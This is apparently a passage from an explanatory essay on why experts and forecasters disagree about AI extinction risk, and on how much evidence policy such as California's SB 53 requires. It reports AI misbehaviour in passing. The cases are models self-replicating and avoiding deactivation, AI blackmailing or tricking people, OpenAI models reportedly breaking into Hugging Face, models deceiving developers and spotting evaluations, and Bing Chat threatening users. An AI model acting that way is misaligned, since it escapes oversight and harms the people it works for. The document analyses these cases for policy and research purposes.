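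No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether laboratory evidence of deception changed machine-learning researchers' minds. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by giving half of a random sample of conference authors a short technical account of the deception experiments, including the prompts and how often the behaviour occurred, and giving the other half an account of an unrelated AI experiment. They could then ask both groups about the risk, once immediately and again six months later.

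Such a study would also show whether researchers stayed sceptical because they lacked evidence. Some might accept that a model deceived its testers but reply that the prompt encouraged it, or that a better-designed system wouldn't do it. These could be fair criticisms of a particular experiment. But if researchers kept the same view however well the experiment was designed to address them, they would probably be sceptical for another reason, such as doubting that AI will become powerful enough for deception to matter.

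## Why informed people stay apart after long debate

A 45-minute briefing or a five-minute reading may fail to persuade because it is short. If so, people who have months to argue and a reason to listen should end up closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tested this twice, and both times the two sides finished almost as far apart as they started.

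### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 of the 169 participants were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They competed in teams for cash prizes, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that helped others forecast more accurately, which gave participants a reason to share good arguments. But a prize for accuracy is a weak incentive on a question about human extinction by 2100, because nobody could collect it if extinction happened.

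The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13 and 0.38 percent. The experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear and biological risks, but the gap was much wider for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

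Critics had several explanations. Scott Alexander, reviewing the tournament in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. He also admitted he had forgotten that intelligent people could think AI was mostly hype, so he wasn't ready to argue with them.

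### Eight weeks with the same opponents

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The organisers expected the other eleven, the "concerned" participants, to answer above 10 percent. Most of this group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

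The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

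Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

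Little of the concerned group's modest drop came from the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like a point from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, about as many lowered their estimates as raised them. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly moved.

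Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the disagreement lasted. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and their accounts of the opposing case closely matched what their opponents wrote. But some still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and a person can repeat an argument correctly without appreciating its strength, as students do in exams.

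People also fail to agree after such an exercise on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects. About 34 percent said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars could test their theories by running a study together, but nobody can run a study to test predictions of extinction by 2100.

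The institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the result is weak evidence about people without a firm view, who probably include most legislators. At the 2026 Harvard event, newcomers often became more worried after a single evening, while self-described experts didn't.

### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. To find out how much a crux matters to someone, we need their chance of catastrophe under each answer. These must fit their overall estimate:

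overall chance = (chance of yes × chance of catastrophe if yes) + (chance of no × chance of catastrophe if no)

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The table shows the answers of two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael and Blake.

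| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 22.9% | 0.20% |

For Yael, 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 comes to 22.9 percent. For Blake, 0.15 × 0.22 + 0.85 × 0.196 comes to 0.20 percent. (Participants gave the other three numbers directly, and the organisers used the formula to work out the chance of catastrophe if the answer is no.)

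Yael and Blake currently disagree by 22.7 percentage points. The gap will grow to about 30.3 points if testers find the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if they don't. The two give different chances that testers will find them, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into one, 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than today's. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35 percent of the gap, apparently because their score measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale instead of by subtraction.

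Nearly all of that small reduction would come from Yael becoming less worried if the testers found nothing. Blake's view would barely change either way. If the testers found the abilities, both would be more worried but further apart.

Yael shouldn't expect the gap to close at all. Weighted by how likely Yael thinks each answer is, Yael's estimates after a yes and after a no must average to the current 22.9 percent, because anyone who can predict which way the evidence will move their estimate should already have moved it. The expected reduction in the gap appears only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and so expects the tests to reassure Yael. Each side can therefore be confident that the same test will leave their own view mostly intact.

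The formula also limits how far a confident sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can give at most a one-in-ten chance to ever raising that estimate to 1 percent, since a tenth of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. The sceptics' small expected changes therefore followed from their low starting estimates.

### Evidence that would move one side only

The two groups wanted to know different things. The concerned group cared most about whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 percent to 6 percent. It would drop to 2 percent if experts accepted a theoretical solution to alignment. Neither result would change the median sceptic's estimate.

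The sceptics cared most about whether the typical superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. They also wanted to know whether anyone would develop a technology capable of killing everybody, and whether an AI would swing an election without being instructed to. They gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory. If METR found the abilities described in the question about it, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, but they saw only a 1 percent chance that METR would find them.

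The answers to several popular questions would not change the median person's estimate of the danger in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI models. An advocate could therefore win the argument on all of these points without changing anyone's estimate.

People can also agree on a fact and draw opposite conclusions from it. Participants were asked to suppose that the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that such growth would be a sign that AI was becoming powerful, while others thought it would be a sign that people could control powerful AI.

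Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single crux they tested could explain roughly 5 to 10 percent of the disagreement. A combination might explain much more, but they didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together. The ranking of most cruxes is also uncertain, because the study relied on 33 quick questions and only 11 people in each group.

### How fast the world changes

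Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

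The sceptics expected the delay because some important tasks might still need people, as self-driving cars have shown, and because robots might improve more slowly than software. They also argued that an AI would need physical power as well as intelligence to take over, and that societies might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems. The concerned participants replied that AI could speed up its own development and could act in the physical world by paying, tricking or blackmailing people.

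The groups gave much more similar answers when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

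(The medians for the separate periods don't add up to the total because each can come from a different person.)

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about timing, but not all of it. The groups also differed on whether a capable AI would have goals that required people to die. The sceptics thought that harmful goals were a small share of the goals an AI might have, while the concerned group expected instrumental convergence, as in Gates's incentives argument. The groups remained far apart even when the question included catastrophes short of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1 percent.

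### Where arguments on a podcast part ways

In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the same kind of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They studied April 2018 to March 2026 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that has featured many AI researchers and executives.

Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. A premise could be a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did each task separately, and a third reconciled their answers. The models also filled in premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but never stated, including about 42 percent of the value judgements.

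The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and found that 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. They then had the models identify the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

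| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the danger is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can keep superintelligence under control permanently. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be gradual and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. He also thinks a personal AI assistant could block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex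 software to run without a single bug for a century or more. He adds that people can recover from an ordinary cyberattack but not from extinction.

Across all the guests, the most common pessimistic story was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic story was that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Others argued that AI won't have dangerous drives because people design it, whereas evolution gave animals theirs. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as "design versus emergence", meaning whether AI's makers can anticipate what it will do.

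Values played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine is worth having, though the sample was too small to be sure. Sceptics of extinction risk already agree that extinction would be terrible, so telling them how terrible it would be probably achieves little.

The low share of factual disagreements is limited evidence that people agree on the important facts. Speakers often choose a fact as a premise because nobody disputes it, as with the impossibility of perpetual motion. We should expect such premises to cause few arguments even where important facts are in doubt.

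Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but deciding where two chains conflict, and why, is harder. The guests also spoke to a host and an audience interested in technology, and may have emphasised mechanisms for that reason. A senator defending a vote might talk much more about values, or about jobs in their state.

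### Facts, defaults and loyalty

Different expectations about speed explain more of the disagreement than a lack of information about AI as it is today. The groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years than over 77, and the sceptics had spent 80 hours on the material and could state the opposing case. Neither the podcast nor the adversarial collaboration suggests that one side is simply uninformed, though they share some weaknesses, including a reliance on what people were willing to say.

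The two groups also began with different defaults about whether to expect fast or slow change. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of theoretical reasoning usually go wrong somewhere. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both defaults have historical support, and we have no rule for deciding which precedent applies to a new kind of machine.

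An estimate of extinction risk can depend more on which outcome is treated as the default than on any fact about AI. Several sceptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If there are five such things and each has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the risk is about 3 percent. Yael and others in the concerned group said that survival requires many things to go right. If there are five of those and each has a 90 percent chance, the risk is about 41 percent. The second calculation gives each step a lower chance of going wrong, yet its risk is 13 times as high. People who set the problem up in these two ways could argue about individual steps for months without noticing that most of their disagreement came from the setup.

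Group loyalty may also play a part. For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they wouldn't change their estimates even if those researchers became much less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a change of mind among thinkers they trust as a sign of important new information. That habit would still keep the groups apart, because each would give little weight to changes of mind in the other.

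### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasters' probabilities with the scores language models later achieved on three standard tests.

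| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts rated these results about 2 to 3.5 times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the three results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. They aren't, because a model that is good at one test tends to be good at the others, so the true ratio is probably much smaller. Superforecasters also expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

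These results are evidence against the assumption that AI will improve slowly, but much weaker evidence against the sceptics' other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone or the chance that people will keep control. A high score in mathematics has little bearing on either. A superforecaster could accept the error, predict powerful AI sooner and barely change their estimate of the risk of extinction.

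The accuracy report scores forecasts made in 2022, so it doesn't show whether either group has since changed its estimate for 2100. But events have tested at least one of the later cruxes. In 2023, participants considered whether developers would try by 2030 to disable an expensive AI system of their own after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic gave this a 5 percent chance and the median concerned participant 30 percent. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That resolves the question as yes if OpenAI's response counts as trying to disable the system. But the median sceptic had said that even a yes would mean a risk of only 0.2 percent.

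### Agreeing without the same number

Many of the sceptics objected to being called unconcerned. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high.

If other sceptics think this way, an advocate may not need to persuade them to raise their estimates. Someone who already considers a small risk unacceptable could support outside testing of AI models without accepting a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and may resent a meeting spent arguing for a higher figure. But the project measured probabilities, not support for particular laws. Two people who both call a risk too high can still disagree about how much to give up to reduce it, and the difference between 0.12 and 20 percent could matter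 a great deal if the remedy is to stop building the most advanced systems.

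## How much proof each audience demands

Some sceptics in the forecasting debate thought that even a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI was too high to accept. People who agree on that can still disagree about how much evidence the government needs before it acts, and about who has to supply it. The duty to supply it, called the burden of proof, matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for AI catastrophe. After inconclusive tests, a company can release its model if the burden lies with those who claim danger, but has to wait if it lies with those who claim safety. The invented senator Ruth Pell and an aircraft engineer could therefore agree on every number in the same test results and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to release the model.

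### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule is to act whenever:

probability of the disaster × loss that acting would avoid > cost of acting

The avoidable loss is usually much smaller than the total loss, because few measures are certain to prevent a disaster. Dividing the cost of a measure by the avoidable loss gives the lowest probability of disaster at which the measure is worthwhile.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion. Pausing the training of the most powerful models would cost $50 billion and have a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would cost $100 million and have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing it.

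| | Pause | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 billion | $100 million |
| Avoidable loss | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Lowest probability that justifies it | 5% | 0.1% |
| Expected saving if the disaster has a 20% chance | $200 billion (act) | $20 billion (act) |
| Expected saving if the disaster has a 0.2% chance | $2 billion (don't act) | $200 million (act) |

Someone who puts the chance at 0.2 percent can support incident reporting and oppose a pause without contradiction. On these invented numbers, an advocate of a pause has to establish a probability 50 times as high as an advocate of reporting does.

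Many people reject this rule when the probability is small and nobody has measured it. No expert can reliably tell whether the true chance is 0.2 percent or 0.02 percent, and at 0.02 percent even the reporting rule would cost more than it saved.

The rule also has strange implications for enormous losses. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would justify spending up to $8 billion on a measure with a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. Anyone can invent a disaster and claim that it has a one-in-a-million chance, and a government that followed the rule would have to pay for protection against all of them. The protection might also carry tiny risks. Slowing AI could delay a vaccine or let a more careless developer take the lead.

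*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a version of this objection from Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI isn't meaningful.

Critics are right that the estimates are guesses. But a government that declines to guess and does nothing is still acting as though the probability were below the threshold. The objection is also more convincing against a one-in-a-million chance than against the 5 percent that the typical AI researcher gave in 2023, which is imprecise but wasn't invented to win an argument.

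### Engineers ask the builder to show safety

Safety engineers put the burden of proof on the builder. Before a chemical plant or a flight-control system goes into service, its builder has to define what the system is for and where it will operate. Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the system could hurt people and trace each one to possible causes, such as a jammed valve or an operator who misreads a display. They estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, design out the worst ones and add safeguards against the rest.

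The builder presents the results in a safety case, and an independent reviewer looks for gaps in the argument.

Testing alone rarely provides enough evidence. Regulators expect that a failure that would bring down a large passenger aircraft will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Meeting the aviation standard this way would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. Engineers therefore combine tests with an understanding of why parts fail, and add backups that are unlikely to fail at the same time.

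Machine-learning researchers rely much more on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

Benchmarks may measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A developer could therefore improve its "safety" score just by building a more capable model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also calls current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc".

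Casper and colleagues suspect that the field's values contribute to the problem. They cite Birhane and colleagues, who found that 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 expressed values related to performance far more often than user rights or ethical principles. However, the sample predates much of the current research on AI safety, and the values researchers express in papers are only indirect evidence of what they would accept as proof of danger.

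Safety engineers also criticise AI researchers for studying a model in isolation. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in 2023 that a risk assessment needs to specify the setting in which an AI system will operate, as developers of self-driving cars do. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point by comparing the safety of a knife with that of a knife on a playground. Specifying the setting is hard for a general-purpose model because its developer can't list everything that millions of people will do with it.

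Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger to warn against relying on a good record. It had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are consistent with a chance of failure as high as 28 percent per flight. (Including all 24 earlier flights by the shuttle fleet lowers this to about 12 percent.)

The burden of proof also shifted before Challenger's last launch. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that the weather was too cold to launch. Robert Lund, the company's head of engineering, later testified that they normally had to show they were ready to fly, but this time they felt they had to prove they weren't. They couldn't, and the launch went ahead.

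A safety case doesn't guarantee safety. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the task as paperwork. An AI company that wants to release a model has a reason to make the same mistake.

AI companies have started to adopt parts of the method. In 2025 Google DeepMind said it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached certain dangerous capability levels. Anthropic published a trial report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging work inside the company was very low. Such arguments usually claim that a model can't do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model reliably behaves as intended. The first claim gets harder to defend as models become more capable.

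Anthropic had already acted on the engineers' principle in May 2025. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But Anthropic had chosen the hazard, run many of the tests and judged the results itself, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator.

### Two answers to the same senators

In December 2023 the US Senate held one of its private AI forums on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The written statements included one by Bourgon (2023), chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and one by Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank.

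| Question | Bourgon | Omaar |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI surpass people at most cognitive tasks? | Probably soon, though the date is hard to forecast | Experts disagree, and it may never happen |
| What would follow? | Loss of control and most likely extinction, unless researchers solve alignment first | Accidents, misuse or military instability could hypothetically cause existential harm |
| What is the evidence? | AI keeps overtaking people at the tasks it automates, and nobody understands how the systems work | Earlier fears about science proved wrong, and it is unclear which AI scenarios experts find most plausible |
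| What should government do? | Test and license advanced models, track AI chips and build a coalition that can halt development | Consider an institute to define and detect human-level AI and plan a response |
| What if the evidence stays inconclusive? | Nobody builds smarter-than-human AI | Development continues |

(Omaar doesn't spell out the last answer, but it follows from the proposal to watch for human-level AI without restricting work on it.)

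Bourgon and Omaar agree on more than the table shows. Bourgon writes that present-day AI poses no existential threat, and Omaar writes that policymakers shouldn't ignore the potential risks. Both want better ways to measure what AI can do. Omaar concedes that policymakers can't know which experts are right, but takes this as a reason to study the danger. Bourgon thinks the lack of understanding is a reason not to build the technology.

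Omaar's main example, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, supports Bourgon's side more than Omaar allows. Some people feared that the particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and it didn't. But before switching it on, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider could produce, without destroying it. That amounted to a safety case, and AI developers have no comparable record to cite for superintelligence.

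Bourgon's argument also has a gap. If nobody understands how these systems work, good outcomes are possible as well as bad ones, so it is hard to be confident that the systems will go wrong. To conclude that extinction is probable, Bourgon must also claim that few of the goals an advanced AI might have are compatible with human survival. Bourgon supports this claim with an analogy to the species that people have driven extinct, but sceptics can reject the analogy.

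Both proposals also depend on a standard that may be hard to meet. Bourgon wants development to wait for a broad scientific consensus that researchers "fully understand the relevant phenomena" and that it is safe to proceed. The forecasters in the last section couldn't agree after eight weeks of debate, so scientists might fail to reach a consensus even if the technology were safe. Omaar warns that an international panel on AI safety could reach only a "brittle consensus" because the research is so thin.

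Omaar suggests modelling the new institute on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Companies could take part voluntarily, and the institute would alert the world if anyone built human-level AI. If Bourgon is right, the alert might come too late, and the company with the most to report might not take part. We can't tell which statement the senators found more convincing, because they heard the discussion in private.

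### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature tried to put much of the burden on developers by passing SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of the most powerful models would have had to write safety protocols before training, make sure they could shut a model down and assess its risks before release, according to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and required a yearly independent audit from 2026. Developers would also have had to keep their test results for as long as a model was available and for five years afterwards, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

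Opponents wanted evidence that the harm was real. Casper and colleagues quote a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties.

Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it covered models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". His message therefore only partly fits Casper and colleagues' account, which presents the veto as an example of demanding evidence for risks that nobody has yet observed.

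Newsom also applied two different standards of evidence. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", presumably a forecast based on measured trends in AI, which researchers could produce before any disaster. But he also praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and state laws about "specific, known risks", and nobody can demonstrate an unprecedented catastrophe in that sense until it happens. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener complained that Newsom had called the risks urgent while insisting on caution, and he rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

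Newsom then turned to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, and other researchers for the trajectory analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting California report in June 2025. They didn't endorse or oppose any bill, but they argued that policymakers should consider not only harms that have already occurred but also evidence from simulations, attempts to make models misbehave and comparisons with other industries. They wrote that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

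The nuclear example is of limited help because physicists had a well-tested theory of chain reactions, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of AI immature. Their account of what had changed since the veto is more persuasive. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and researchers had found more signs that models could deceive their developers and detect when someone was evaluating them. Bommasani and colleagues noted that these effects were still benign and that test settings often differ from real use.

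They recommended more disclosure by companies, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Under their motto, "trust but verify", the government would use the companies' expertise but have independent experts check it.

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. The legislature's findings cite the report and list loss of control as a possible danger. The law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, even if such harm has never happened before (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation).

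SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law sets no minimum standard for the evidence, so a developer with weak evidence can comply by describing it honestly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a "very light-touch approach" that only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

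The legislature had already narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. It dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. It also made assessments of companies' internally used models confidential.

The law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, even if it causes no harm, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It makes an exception for deception during a test designed to produce it, and sceptical researchers also tend to discount such deception.

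Better evidence may have helped persuade Newsom to sign SB 53, but it was also a much easier bill to sign than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have let the state stop a release, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to explain their safety practices. Under the decision rule, a less burdensome measure needs less proof, so Newsom could have signed SB 53 without being any more worried than he was in 2024. He might also have welcomed a law based on a report he had commissioned.

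### What regulators accept as evidence

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to requiring a safety case. Companies can choose to follow the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before selling one of the most advanced models in Europe, a company that follows it must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The evidence can include model tests, data on past incidents, forecasts, expert opinion and outside evaluations. The company has to consider loss of control even though no such catastrophe has occurred.

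The code also requires a safety margin to allow for the limits of the evidence, but AI companies have no agreed way to calculate its size. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the AI Office could receive two well-argued reports that rely on different standards.

Illinois's law relies on outside audits of the largest developers, the kind of check that California's legislature removed from SB 53. An audit makes it harder for a company to claim falsely that it followed a procedure. However, an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised without knowing whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous model.

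In February 2025 Casper and colleagues compared governments on 15 policies that would produce evidence about AI, such as risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They counted nine fully in place in the EU and five partly. Britain and the United States each had only one fully in place, a government AI institute. SB 53 has since put several of the others into California law.

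### Whether to wait for better evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", which Bommasani and colleagues quote. Policymakers who act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all.

This wording makes acting early sound fairly harmless. A sceptic would add that an unnecessary restriction could delay a medical treatment or protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Someone who expects these harms to be large will reasonably demand more proof.

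In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They also wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with other technology, such as a search engine.

Good reasons support this view. A law based on a wrong guess can stay in force for decades because companies and agencies organise themselves around it. Research on marginal risk can also point to a better remedy. If terrorists can already find instructions for making a pathogen, a government might do more good by making laboratories check who orders dangerous genetic material, which would help whether or not the terrorists used AI.

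Other people use the absence of evidence to argue for dealing with present harms first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports that policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as speculative, and largely supports their priorities. It argues there was still "plenty of time" to solve alignment, because AI agents weren't close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That assessment of AI agents is already out of date. Even at the time, the lack of evidence that a danger was close did little to show how far away it was.

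Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, so they know more about openly offensive answers than about subtle prejudice. And many academic computer scientists have received money from the technology companies that regulation would affect.

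They add that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They invite readers to guess whether three quotations calling for more evidence come from debates about AI, tobacco or climate change. They also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors.

Undisclosed ties don't make an argument wrong, but the comparison with tobacco is also selective. Casper and colleagues chose historical warnings that turned out to be right, just as Omaar chose one that turned out to be wrong. To learn how often an early warning is worth acting on, we would need a fair sample of past warnings, including those people have forgotten because nothing happened.

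Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, much like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation controls how they work, such as by requiring them to assess and document risks, much as food companies have to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

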